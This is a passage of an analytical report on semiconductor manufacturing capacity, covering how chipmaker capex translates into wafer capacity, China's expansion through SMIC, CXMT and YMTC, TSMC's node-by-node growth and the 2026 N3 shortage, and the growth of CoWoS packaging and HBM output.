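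Capex rose by about 70% between 2019 and 2022, while capacity rose by about a quarter. The difference is partly because capex measures one year's spending, while capacity accumulates over many years. Suppose a company with a capacity of 100,000 wpm spends enough each year to add 6,000. If it doubles its spending, it adds 12,000 wpm and its capacity grows by 12%. If it then cuts spending by 10%, it still adds 10,800 wpm and its capacity grows by another 9.6%. World capacity could therefore keep growing in 2023 while spending fell.

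Much of the money also went to chips on newer nodes, which were not the scarcest. Evertiq's *Semi industry capex forecasted to reach over $190B this year* lists thirteen companies that planned to raise their spending by 40% or more in 2022. Their combined spending had risen by $23.1 billion from 2020 to 2021, and three-quarters of that increase came from TSMC and Intel, which invest mainly in newer nodes. Nine of the others, including Texas Instruments, Infineon and GlobalFoundries, mainly make chips on older nodes. These nine doubled their combined spending from $5.4 billion in 2020 to $11.1 billion in 2021, about 7% of the industry's total that year, and planned to spend $20.2 billion in 2022. The list leaves out companies with steadier budgets, so it probably exaggerates how strongly makers of older chips responded.

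Chipmakers cut their spending plans as demand weakened. In March 2022, IC Insights forecast that capex would rise 24% that year, then lowered its forecast to 21% in August and 19% in November. The actual rise was 15%, according to *Semiconductor CapEx down in 2023* (Jewell, 2023). In November 2022, IC Insights also forecast that capex would fall 19% in 2023, partly because of new American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. That forecast was too pessimistic, as Gartner later put the fall at 10.2%.

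The delay between spending and new capacity was long and irregular. Projects to increase capacity at 167 fabs and lines were expected to account for more than 84% of equipment spending in 2022. Machines installed in finished buildings could raise output within a year or so. New buildings took longer. Companies began some in 2022, planning to open them in 2024, but then postponed the opening to 2025. Knometa projected that the industry would add 23.1 million wafers of yearly capacity in 2025, 25% more than it added in 2021 and 69% more than in 2020, so the apparent return on the spending boom depends heavily on the comparison year.

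## China's expansion since 2018

Chip capacity in China grew by about 17% a year from 2018 to 2021, assuming a forecast for 2021 was right. SEMI's later figures show growth of 12 to 15% a year. China started with about an eighth of the world's capacity, so unlike Samsung's growth rates in the early 1980s, these did not depend on a tiny base. However, nearly all of the growth that can be traced to particular products was in memory and older-node chips.

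### Growth by year and product

In *Mainland China Wafer Production Capacity Growth Fastest in World* (2019), SEMI forecast that Chinese capacity would grow by 12% a year from 2015 to 2020. The yearly growth figures that followed were all at least 12%, and most were higher.

| Year | Growth in Chinese capacity | Chips counted | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14% | Integrated circuits | Estimate |
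| 2020 | 21% | Integrated circuits | Estimate |
| 2021 | at least 17% | Integrated circuits | Forecast |
| 2023 | 12% | All | Estimate |
| 2024 | 15% | All | Forecast |
| 2025 | 14% | All | Forecast |

Chinese capacity would have grown 1.61-fold over the first three years. SEMI put growth in Taiwan, the next fastest region, at only 3 to 4% in those years. The yearly rates and additions below are derived from SEMI's figures for growth by product from 2019 to the end of 2021.

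| Product | Total growth | Growth per year | Capacity at end of 2021 (wpm) | Implied addition (wpm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 95% | 25% | 1.5 million | 730,000 |
| Foundry | 47% | 14% | 2.0 million | 640,000 |
| Analog | 29% | 9% | 120,000 | 27,000 |

The yearly rates assume that the growth took three years. This seems right, because the three products together grew 1.63-fold, almost exactly as much as the yearly figures imply. SEMI described foundries as the largest source of the gains, but its percentages imply that memory added slightly more.

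Foreign companies built much of this capacity. Chinese-owned firms went from almost no memory capacity to 300,000 wafers a month, accounting for about two-fifths of the country's increase. Most of the rest came from plants that Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel ran in China. Chinese companies' share of the country's total chip capacity had fallen from 60% in 2012 to 57%.

There is no final figure for 2021 on the same basis. The nearest check is a Semiconductor Industry Association finding that China added nearly 500,000 wafer starts a month in the 14 months to November 2021 (reported in eeNews Europe's *China is gaining chip production market share rapidly, says SIA*). If these are 200mm equivalents, capacity grew by about 14% a year, somewhat less than SEMI expected. That would lower the three-year average only from 17% to 16%.

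China kept expanding when the chip market weakened. Its capacity grew by 12% in 2023, to 7.6 million wafers a month by SEMI's count, while capacity in the rest of the world grew by 3 to 4%. SEMI (2024) forecast in June of that year that China's capacity would reach 10.1 million wafers a month in 2025. On these figures, China would account for about three-fifths of the capacity added worldwide in 2024 and 2025.

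### SMIC, CXMT and YMTC

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, is the only one of the three main Chinese producers with a consistent public record of capacity. The table combines SMIC's own results for 2022 and 2023 with later figures from TechNode's *SMIC's revenue topped $8 billion in 2024* (2025), TrendForce and UDN's *中芯好猛Q3獲利增1.2倍 三項業務爆發推升*. Full-year shipment figures are from SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026).

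| | Capacity at end of period (wpm, 200mm equivalents) | Growth | Utilisation | Wafers shipped (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 714,000 | – | 92% | 7.1 |
| 2023 | 806,000 | 13% | 75% | 5.9 |
| 2024 | 948,000 | 18% | 85.6% | 8.0 |
| 2025 | 1,059,000 | 12% | 93.5% | 9.7 |
| Q3 2026 | 1,116,000 | 5% in nine months | 97.3% | 3.0 (one quarter) |

SMIC's capacity grew by 14% a year from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, about as fast as China's total capacity. It is growing more slowly in 2026, when the company planned to add capacity for about 40,000 300mm wafers a month, according to Quartr's *Semiconductor Manufacturing International (981) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. That would be growth of 8.5%. In 2022, SMIC said its new fabs would eventually provide 340,000 300mm wafers a month, or 765,000 in 200mm equivalents, as DIGITIMES reported. From the end of 2022 to September 2026, its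 total capacity rose by just over half that amount.

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes DRAM, has grown much faster from a smaller base. We have to rely on outside estimates, all counted in 300mm wafers, instead of company figures.

- Citrini Research puts CXMT at 40,000 wafers a month in 2020 and expects 350,000 by the end of 2026, according to TweakTown. That would be growth of 44% a year.
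- DIGITIMES reports output of 100,000 a month in early 2024 and 200,000 a year later. These are wafers produced, so fuller use of existing lines may explain part of the doubling.
- The blog Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) gives capacity of about 290,000 at the end of 2025, without a clear source.
- Counterpoint Research put capacity at 320,000 in mid-2026, with 420,000 planned by 2027. Morningstar expects 325,000 at the end of 2026.

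If the Borecraft figure is about right, the year-end forecasts imply growth of 12% to 21% in 2026. SemiAnalysis expects more growth, with CXMT adding 85,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2026, compared with 105,000 for Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together, according to The Korea Herald's *Where CXMT's IPO money is going*. CXMT had 7.67% of world DRAM sales in late 2025. Samsung's memory sales grew by about 32% a year when it had a similar share, but bits per wafer and prices also affected that figure.

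CXMT plans to expand more slowly in the longer term. Counterpoint reports that the company aims to double its capacity by 2030 and triple it by 2035, which works out to about 17 to 19% a year until 2030 and 12 to 13% a year over the whole period.

Capacity data are poorest for Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes NAND flash. Borecraft estimates the capacity of YMTC's two fabs at about 200,000 wafers a month and reports plans for three more of 100,000 each. The first new fab is due to start ramping up in late 2026, and about half of its capacity may go to DRAM. YMTC's share of NAND revenue rose from 8% to 13% in the year to early 2026, according to Counterpoint figures in Global Times' *Chinese chipmaker CXMT set to list in Shanghai*. Higher prices contributed to YMTC's sales, so its revenue share does not show how much capacity it added.

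### Whether the new capacity was used

Much of SMIC's new capacity stood idle at first. Utilisation fell to 68.1% in the first quarter of 2023 and stayed below 80% for the rest of the year, according to Yicai Global's *Increased depreciation, lower capacity utilization, SMIC's 2023 net profit fell*. SMIC still added capacity for 92,000 wafers a month in 2023 and 142,000 in 2024, when SEMI warned that China risked building too much.

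Demand then caught up, and SMIC shipped 65% more wafers in 2025 than in 2023. Its average capacity rose by 32% and its utilisation by 25% (1.32 × 1.25 = 1.65), so fuller use of existing lines accounted for a little less than half of the increase. With utilisation at 97.3%, SMIC can gain almost nothing more from using those lines more fully.

SMIC's reported utilisation may overstate how much of its installed capacity it uses. It reported 93.5% for 2025, but its shipments were about 81% of what its average capacity that year could have produced. The gap may arise because SMIC leaves new lines out of the calculation until they are ready for production. Shipments as a share of potential output were 64% in 2023 and 91% in the third quarter of 2026, so utilisation has risen, though its exact level is uncertain.

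Lower prices may have helped fill the fabs. SMIC's average price per wafer fell by 3% in 2025, according to The Standard, though a change in product mix could have the same effect. By 2026 the company was raising prices. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* attributes the recovery mainly to American export controls, which prevent Chinese AI companies from having TSMC or Samsung make their most advanced processors and so leave SMIC with a captive market.

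That can't be the whole explanation. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the surge came mostly from AI-related chips other than CPUs and GPUs, such as those that manage power. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, had even higher utilisation, at 102.8%, although it doesn't mass-produce 7nm-class chips, which SMIC alone does in China. Older lines were also filling up elsewhere. Average utilisation of 200mm lines at the world's ten largest foundries reached 88% in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce data in Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026).

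### How the companies paid for it

SMIC spent $23.7 billion on plant and equipment from 2023 to 2025, as much as its revenue over the same period. Chipmakers worldwide spent 32% of their sales on plant and equipment at the peak of the 1990s boom. SMIC's operations generated $9.7 billion in cash over the three years, so it needed other funding for more than half of the spending. Its borrowings rose by $4.6 billion, and outside investors' stakes in its subsidiaries rose by $3.8 billion. It also drew on financial reserves.

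SEMI names government funding as one of the forces behind China's expansion, but SMIC's totals do not show how much of its loans and equity came from the state. SMIC reported $647 million in government funding as income, less than 3% of its spending on plant. If state support was decisive for SMIC, it must have come mainly through equity and loans rather than these grants.

The owners accepted poor returns. SMIC earned between 2.4% and 4.6% a year on shareholders' equity from 2023 to 2025, and its gross margin was about half its 2022 level of 38%. Hua Hong Semiconductor's gross margin was only 11.8% in 2025, even though its fabs ran at 106.1% of capacity. New plants bring large depreciation charges from the start, and KrASIA's *SMIC posts revenue growth in Q4 as expansion weighs on margins* describes how these offset the benefit of high utilisation at SMIC.

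CXMT's finances look more like Samsung's in the 1980s. It lost 16.3 billion yuan in 2023 on revenue of 9.1 billion, according to TrendForce's *China's H1 industrial profits rise*. TechInsights estimated CXMT's capex that year at $6–7 billion, according to a news report reposted on SemiWiki. That is about five times its revenue, compared with roughly three times at Samsung in 1984 and 1985.

Like Samsung, CXMT had capacity ready when a shortage came. Its gross margin rose from −2.19% in 2023 to 41.02% in 2025, according to Tech Buzz China, and it raised about $8.6 billion on the stock market in July 2026. The margin depends on high memory prices, and CXMT warned investors in its prospectus not to expect recent results to continue.

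### Equipment and export controls

Chinese foundries needed equipment as well as money, and they expanded mostly on older nodes, for which they could buy equipment more freely. In 2026 SMIC was still adding 300mm capacity for mature processes at its plants in Shanghai, Beijing, Tianjin and Shenzhen, according to UDN's *中芯國際發布半年報 淨利按年大增1.11倍*. CXMT also relies on older lithography. Citrini says it builds fabs in about 12 months, while TSMC's Wei said construction alone takes two to three years.

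American export controls have both spurred and slowed capacity growth. SMIC (2022) complained that its place on the Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to named companies, had created many obstacles. Late deliveries of "bottleneck equipment" then delayed mass production at its Jingcheng fab by one or two quarters. Access to tools also limits CXMT's plans for further fabs, according to *China's CXMT targets 30 percent DRAM memory market share by 2030* (Tom's Hardware).

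But the controls also gave companies a reason to invest early. SEMI attributed part of China's expansion to efforts to offset the controls. A chipmaker that expects tighter rules may buy machines before it has room or demand for them, so its spending rises immediately and its capacity rises later. SMIC's accounts fit this pattern. The value of its plant and equipment rose by 73% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, while its capacity rose by 48%. In 2025 it spent 10% more than in 2024 but added 22% less capacity. Zhao attributed spending above the original plan partly to longer delivery times. These figures don't prove that SMIC stockpiled machines, because more expensive machines could also explain them.

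Domestic suppliers have replaced some foreign equipment. CXMT is expected to spend much of a reported 34.9-billion-yuan expansion on Chinese machines, according to International Business Times' *CXMT Shares Slip 1.4% as China's DRAM Champion Eyes $5.2 Billion Expansion*. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment claims that customers have used its lithography machines in producing more than 10 million wafers. Global Times, a state newspaper, reported the claim without independent confirmation in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. The claim concerns dry lithography, an older technique than the one used for the finest layers.

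The export controls seem to have had little net effect on China's total capacity so far. Growth was lower after 2022 than in 2019–2021, but the base was larger and SEMI was counting more kinds of chips. The controls have had a clearer effect on which chips China can make.

### Limits at advanced nodes

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on the wafer with light. The finest patterns are easiest to print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines for production. SMIC cannot buy them. It makes its 7nm-class and 5nm-class chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to Yeni Akit's *SMIC, fason çip üretiminde TSMC ve Samsung’un ardından üçüncü sırada*, a Turkish news report.

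A DUV machine has to print the densest layers in several passes. Suppose a chip needs 40 lithography passes, and a denser version needs three extra passes for each of ten layers. The total rises to 70, so the same machines can process only 57% as many wafers. Extra passes can also cause more defects, which can lower the number of good chips per wafer. SMIC would therefore need more machines for each additional advanced chip, and the controls restrict their supply.

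China's overall growth rate is a poor guide to its advanced capacity. In 2020, SMIC had installed capacity for just 15,000 wafers, presumably per month, on its FinFET processes, which make the raised transistors used at its 14nm node and below. Even if these were 300mm wafers, doubling that capacity would have taken less than a third of the capacity SMIC added in 2025. Advanced output could therefore have multiplied without much effect on the total, and some of the increase could have come from machines moved from older products.

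The 17% rate is therefore a poor forecast for leading-edge chips, whether in China or elsewhere. TSMC can buy EUV machines and charge far more per wafer than SMIC can, but leading-edge wafers need more processing than mature-node wafers. China's experience is more useful as evidence of how fast capacity grows when companies can invest for years with little profit. National capacity grew by at most 21% in any year for which SEMI gives a figure. Long delivery times and export controls probably held that rate down, so a country with unrestricted access to equipment might have expanded faster.

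## TSMC and leading-edge logic, 2010–2028

TSMC's total capacity doubled between 2014 and 2023, or about 8% growth a year, and has grown more slowly since. Capacity at its newest nodes is growing much faster. TSMC plans to expand its 2nm generation by 70% a year between 2026 and 2028. The newest nodes matter most for AI, but a single node's growth rate overstates how fast the company is expanding, because every new node starts from almost nothing.

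### Total capacity and spending

TSMC publishes its total capacity each year as a round number of 300mm-equivalent wafers, counting all its fabs, old and new. The figures below for 2024 and 2025 come from TSMC's 2024 annual report and *Fab Capacity*. Those for 2018 and 2020 come from profiles of TSMC on the websites of Arm, a chip designer, and Jobstreet, a recruitment service. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, gives more precise figures for 2014 and 2023.

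| Year | Capacity (million 300mm equivalents a year) | Growth per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 8.18 | – |
| 2018 | over 12 (expected) | 10–12% |
| 2020 | over 12 | little or none |
| 2023 | about 16.5 | 8–11% |
| 2024 | about 17 | about 3% |
| 2025 | over 17 | under 6% |

The growth rates assume that "over 12 million" means between 12 and 13 million, and that "over 17 million" means less than 18 million.

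TSMC's capacity of 17 million wafers a year is about 1.4 million a month, or 3.2 million in 200mm equivalents, which is roughly a tenth of world capacity. TSMC has grown somewhat faster than the industry, though unevenly. Its capacity rose by 27 to 38% between 2020 and 2023, a period that includes the investment boom of 2021 and 2022, but by only 3 to 9% over the next two years.

The slowdown came despite heavy spending. TSMC's capex from 2023 to 2025 totalled $101 billion, according to DIGITIMES. Finance chief Wendell Huang put the 2025 figure at $40.9 billion in the *TSM Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, which leaves an average of about $30 billion a year for 2023 and 2024.

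| Year | TSMC capex ($ billion) | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | about 30 a year | – | Actual (average) |
| 2025 | 40.9 | +36% on that average | Actual |
| 2026 | 60–64 | +47% to +56% | Company budget |
| 2027 | 75–90 | +21% to +45% on the middle of the 2026 budget | Analysts' forecasts |

Delays and the higher cost of newer processes help explain why capacity grew so little, as they do across the industry. DIGITIMES reports that equipping a fab for 1,000 wafers a month takes significantly more capital at 2nm than at 3nm, and still more at A14, the node due in 2028. The same budget therefore adds less wafer capacity with each generation.

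TSMC initially budgeted $52–56 billion for 2026, raised the range to $60–64 billion in July, and kept it there in October. It had spent $40.64 billion by the end of September, including $13.84 billion in the third quarter, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach even the bottom of the range, it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 40% more than in the third.

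TSMC has given no figure for 2027. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average forecast of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey.

TSMC can pay for this more easily than Samsung could in the 1980s or SMIC could in the 2020s. In the second quarter of 2026, it generated NT$783 billion in cash from operations and spent NT$496 billion on capex, equal to 63% of that cash. If it had paid no dividends, it could have invested over 50% more without borrowing.

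### Epoch AI's estimate of capacity growth

In 2024 Epoch AI used TSMC's record to estimate how fast capacity could grow if the company invested much more. Between 2014 and 2023, TSMC's capex grew by 15% a year and its wafer capacity by 8%, so capacity grew about 0.53 times as fast as spending. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow by 50% a year. If capex grew at that rate and the ratio stayed the same, capacity would grow by:

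50% × (8 ÷ 15) ≈ 27% a year

Epoch applied the same ratio to capex growth of between 30% and 70%, which gives capacity growth of 16% to 37%.

The calculation assumes that production is proportional to capex raised to some power. Multiplying the percentages only approximates this rule, and the approximation gets worse as growth rises. The exact exponent is ln 1.08 ÷ ln 1.15 = 0.55. If capex grows by 50%, production grows by a factor of 1.5^0.55 = 1.25, or 25% instead of 27%. If capex grows by 70%, production grows by 34% instead of 37%.

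The assumption itself causes a larger error, because capacity accumulates over many years. The ratio between capex growth and capacity growth can be fairly stable after a long period of steady growth, but capacity responds slowly if capex suddenly accelerates.

Suppose a company's capacity has just grown by 8%, to 100 units. Its capex had been growing by 15% a year and the capacity it added each year by 8%, so the cost of each added unit was rising by about 6.5% a year (1.15 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 1.065). Capex now starts growing by 50% a year. The table compares Epoch's ratio with a year-by-year sum of the new capacity, for two rates of cost growth.

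| Years since capex accelerated | Epoch's ratio | Added up, cost per unit rising 6.5% a year | Added up, cost per unit rising 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 160 | 125 | 122 |
| 3 | 203 | 146 | 139 |
| 5 | 326 | 216 | 188 |
| Growth per year over five years | 27% | 17% | 13% |

Even the lower figures are generous, because they assume that spending adds capacity in the same year.

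Epoch's ratio would eventually stop being too high. If capex grew by 50% a year and costs rose by 6.5%, capacity growth would reach 27% in the sixth year and continue towards 41%. However, TSMC could hardly sustain that capex growth for so long. Its results and forecasts imply revenue of about $176 billion in 2026, so a capex budget of $62 billion would be 35% of revenue. *The Reordering To AI/HPC* (Bajarin, 2026) reports that TSMC raised its five-year target for revenue growth to about 25% a year in January. If revenue grew at that rate from 2026 and capex grew by 50%, capex would reach half of revenue in 2028 and all of it by 2032.

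TSMC's record since 2023 also suggests the ratio is unstable. Capex in 2025 was 36% higher than the average of the previous two years, but capacity grew by less than 6%. Two years of rounded figures are weak evidence, and capacity may grow faster as new fabs open. Still, if the cost per wafer keeps rising, each additional dollar will buy less capacity than it did between 2014 and 2023.

Epoch itself projected that production of leading-edge wafers would grow by 5 to 20% a year until 2030, rather than by 27%. The lower range fits the year-by-year calculation better.

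A ratio based on all of TSMC's wafers could also be too low for the newest nodes. Epoch estimated that in early 2024 TSMC was producing about 130,000 wafers a month at 5nm and 50,000 at 3nm, together roughly 13% of its capacity. Epoch's range for leading-edge production was 100,000 to 330,000 wafers a month. TSMC is putting 70 to 80% of its 2026 budget into advanced processes. Because most of the money goes to a small part of its capacity, that part can grow much faster than the total.

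### Growth at a single node

TSMC began volume production at N2, its 2nm node, in the fourth quarter of 2025. According to The Standard, it expects the combined capacity of N2 and A16, a variant of N2 that delivers power through the back of the chip, to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. That would be a 2.9-fold increase in two years.

The increase will probably be uneven. In October 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that capacity for the N2 family would more than double in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). If the target for 2028 has not changed, growth that year would be at most 45%. Because the base would be twice as large by then, TSMC could still add almost as many wafers in 2028 as in 2027.

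Growth is even faster at the start. N2's share of wafer revenue rose from 3% in the second quarter of 2026 to 8% in the third, so its revenue roughly tripled in three months. Taipei Times reported that TSMC was bringing N2 into production at five fabs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung that year. A company can equip several fabs at once, but it can't keep tripling their number.

N3, the 3nm node, entered volume production in 2022, and TSMC is now expanding it partly by converting machines from N5. TSMC is also using spare capacity at N7 and N5 to support N3 production, and says it is getting more wafers out of its existing fabs. N3's share of wafer revenue rose from 25% in the first quarter of 2026 to 33% in the third, while total revenue grew by 30%, so N3 revenue rose by about 70% in two quarters.

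New buildings can explain little of that increase, because at least three of the four N3 fabs TSMC is adding will not start production until the second half of 2027 or later. Conversions, higher productivity and fuller use of existing lines must have contributed, and higher prices may also have.

This example shows how a node's growth rate relates to the company's. The numbers are invented, except for N2's 70% growth rate and TSMC's approximate total in 2026. In the example, TSMC converts 40,000 wafers a month of capacity from N5 to N3 without losing any, and capacity at older nodes stays constant.

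| Capacity (thousand wpm) | 2026 | 2028 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 family | 100 | 289 | 70% |
| N3 | 130 | 200 | 24% |
| N5 | 120 | 80 | −18% |
| All nodes at 5nm and below | 350 | 569 | 28% |
| Older nodes | 1,070 | 1,070 | 0% |
| Whole company | 1,420 | 1,639 | 7% |

In this example, N2 capacity grows ten times as fast as the whole company's. More than half of N3's growth is capacity moved from N5, which adds nothing to the combined figure for 5nm and below. An AI forecast should therefore use the combined figure, unless the forecast is for a processor that can be made on only one node.

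### SEMI's forecast for 7nm and below

In June 2025, SEMI forecast the combined capacity of all chipmakers at 7nm and below. This category includes N7, N5, N3 and N2, so converting a line from one of these nodes to another does not count as growth.

| Year | Capacity at 7nm and below (wpm) | Growth per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 850,000 | – |
| 2025 | 982,000 | 15% |
| 2026 | 1.16 million | 18% |
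| 2028 | 1.4 million | 10–11% |

Growth over the four years averages about 14% a year, twice the rate SEMI expected for all 300mm capacity. (SEMI gives the total increase as 69%, which implies slightly more than 1.4 million wafers in 2028.)

SEMI expected capacity at 2nm and below to rise from less than 200,000 wafers a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 in 2028. That increase would account for roughly 70% of the growth at 7nm and below over those three years. The 2025 figure looks high if it refers to working production lines, since TSMC started volume production at N2 only at the end of that year. SEMI also counts companies other than TSMC, and the OECD found that its data tend to overstate capacity at the newest nodes.

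The ratio of capacity growth to spending growth also depends heavily on what each figure includes. SEMI projected that spending on equipment for advanced processes would grow by 18% a year from 2024 to 2028, so capacity would grow almost 0.8 times as fast as spending, compared with 0.53 times in Epoch's figures for TSMC. At a ratio of 0.8, spending growth of 50% would give capacity growth of about 40%. SEMI's ratio uses forecasts and leaves out buildings, so it is no more reliable than Epoch's, but the difference shows how uncertain the 27% estimate is.

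SEMI made this forecast before TSMC doubled its yearly capex from its 2023–2024 level. The extra money should raise 2028 capacity to the extent that TSMC uses it to equip buildings already standing or nearly finished. Fabs that TSMC begins in 2026 would add little by then. If capacity reached 1.6 million wafers a month in 2028 instead of 1.4 million, growth from 2024 would average 17% a year.

### The N3 shortage

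In 2026 Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD began moving their main AI processors to N3. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected demand to push N3 utilisation above 100% in the second half of the year, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). TSMC was sending some N3 process steps to other fabs to get more wafers from its N3 lines.

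TSMC's output of wafers for AI processors has grown much faster than its total capacity. The company projected that demand for AI accelerator wafers would grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 82% a year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. TSMC could meet much of this added demand by giving AI customers a larger share of its output, since their initial share was small.

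The room to make more AI chips by taking wafers from other products is running out at N3. SemiAnalysis estimated that AI chips would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. If total N3 output stayed the same, AI chips would get 43% more wafers, and other products would lose about two-thirds of theirs. Switching all the remaining N3 wafers to AI chips would then raise AI output by only another 16%.

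The wafers that AI customers could take over are mainly those now used for smartphone chips. Higher memory prices have weakened demand for phones, which frees some N3 capacity. SemiAnalysis calculated that moving a quarter of smartphone N3 wafer starts to AI would be enough for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7.

SemiAnalysis argued that TSMC had badly underestimated demand and expanded too late. The AI investment boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capex did not pass its previous peak until 2025. SemiAnalysis expected the shortage to last at least two more years. Bajarin, an industry analyst, estimated in January 2026 that TSMC's wafer supply was 20 to 25% below what customers would have bought, and that the company could use three or four more fabs. He considered CoWoS packaging an even tighter constraint. Closing the wafer gap would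 produce a one-time increase in output of 25 to 33%.

The criticism is easier to make in hindsight. A new fab takes three to five years to reach full output, so TSMC would have had to commit to one by 2023 at the latest, during the industry's slump, for it to be running fully in 2026. Epoch AI did not foresee a wafer shortage either, even in 2024. It calculated that two million Nvidia H100 processors, the projected shipments for that year, would need only about 5% of TSMC's 5nm capacity. It expected packaging and memory to limit AI chip production, and assumed that data-centre GPUs would take around 20% of leading-edge wafers through 2030.

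TSMC also had reason to fear building too much. Bajarin puts the cost of a new fab at about $30 billion and says fabs lose money when utilisation falls below 75 to 80%. TSMC's utilisation fell to 41% in the slump of 2001. Wei said in January 2026 that he believed AI demand was real but that the industry's history of booms and slumps made him nervous.

This defence is weaker for 2024. AI demand was growing quickly by then, and TSMC's capex was still below its old peak. Higher spending that year might not have produced a finished fab by 2026, but it could have shortened the shortage in 2027 and 2028.

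### Fabs under construction in late 2026

In October 2026 Wei said TSMC was expanding at unprecedented speed, with nearly 25 projects under construction worldwide. The company plans 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six more abroad, according to 张. These figures combine wafer fabs with packaging plants, so they cannot be converted into wafer capacity.

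TSMC has given start dates for three of its four additional N3 fabs.

| Fab | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

TSMC is installing machines in the Arizona fab, and production should start slightly earlier than planned. TSMC changed its plan for the Japanese fab from other products to 3nm because of strong demand.

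In July TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, bringing its planned total there to $265 billion. Wei said the additional money would probably pay for four or more fabs, including packaging plants, but the schedule would depend on the market. TSMC is also considering sites in Texas and discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip plant planned by Elon Musk. Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any such fab.

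Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reports that Wei said in October that AI demand was still far above supply, but that TSMC was planning prudently for 2027 because rising component prices were hurting consumer markets. Huang had said in July that TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, because it prepares capacity with its equipment suppliers well in advance. His statement applies to the expansion TSMC has chosen, and suppliers might not be able to support a much faster one. New fabs take so long to build and fill that TSMC's growth through 2028 depends on the buildings already under way, the machines it can install in them and the older lines it can convert.

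## Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory since 2022

If current estimates are right, TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the packaging process that joins AI processors to their memory, will have grown about ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2026, slightly more than doubling every year. Makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have also raised output quickly, but largely by taking wafers from ordinary DRAM, and the world's total memory capacity is hardly growing.

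### What CoWoS and HBM lines do

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate". In the basic version, TSMC builds interposers on a silicon wafer. An interposer is a thin layer of silicon with wiring on its surface and copper-filled holes, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), running through it. TSMC places finished processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on each interposer, saws the wafer apart, and mounts each piece on a larger substrate that connects it to a circuit board. The interposer's dense connections let data move between processor and memory at very high rates, as TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* explains.

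A new CoWoS line lets TSMC package dies that other lines already make, but it produces no additional processors or memory, because an interposer does no computing.

To make HBM, a memory maker etches TSVs through the dies on a DRAM wafer, thins the wafer, stacks the dies and connects them vertically. According to Tech Times' *SK hynix DRAM Capacity Roadmap Revealed* (2026), HBM needs nearly 20 more manufacturing steps than ordinary DRAM.

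TSMC can add CoWoS lines faster than wafer fabs because the wiring on an interposer is much coarser than the circuits on a processor. Equipment makers cited by TrendForce point out that CoWoS does not need EUV lithography tools, which cost more than $150 million each, so a unit of capacity takes less capital. TSMC can also use buildings designed for other purposes. By December 2024 it had bought an LCD factory from the Taiwanese company Innolux and expected to begin small-scale production there a year later, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024). Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* expects that factory to exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026. That would at least match TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024. It would have taken about two years, whereas a new wafer fab takes three to five years to reach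 full output.

HBM output can grow quickly because the DRAM fabs already exist. A memory maker only has to add machines for the extra steps and make less ordinary DRAM. Once it has switched as many wafers to HBM as it is willing to, HBM output can grow no faster than its total DRAM wafer capacity, apart from gains in bits per wafer.

Neither kind of line is easy to expand. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that a packaging plant needs specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers. Equipment delivery times have since risen from a range of three to six months to as long as eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, gives at least seven to nine months. By July 2026 TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment of all kinds as it had originally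 estimated.

### CoWoS capacity by year

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so every figure in the table is an outside estimate. The growth figures use the midpoint of each range, except for 2027, where they use both ends.

| End of year | CoWoS capacity at TSMC (wpm) | Growth during the year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14,000–15,000 | – | Estimate |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 159% | Estimate |
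| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 87% | Estimate |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 86% | Projection |
| 2027 | 200,000–227,000 | 54–75% | Reported targets |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 15–30% | Press reports |

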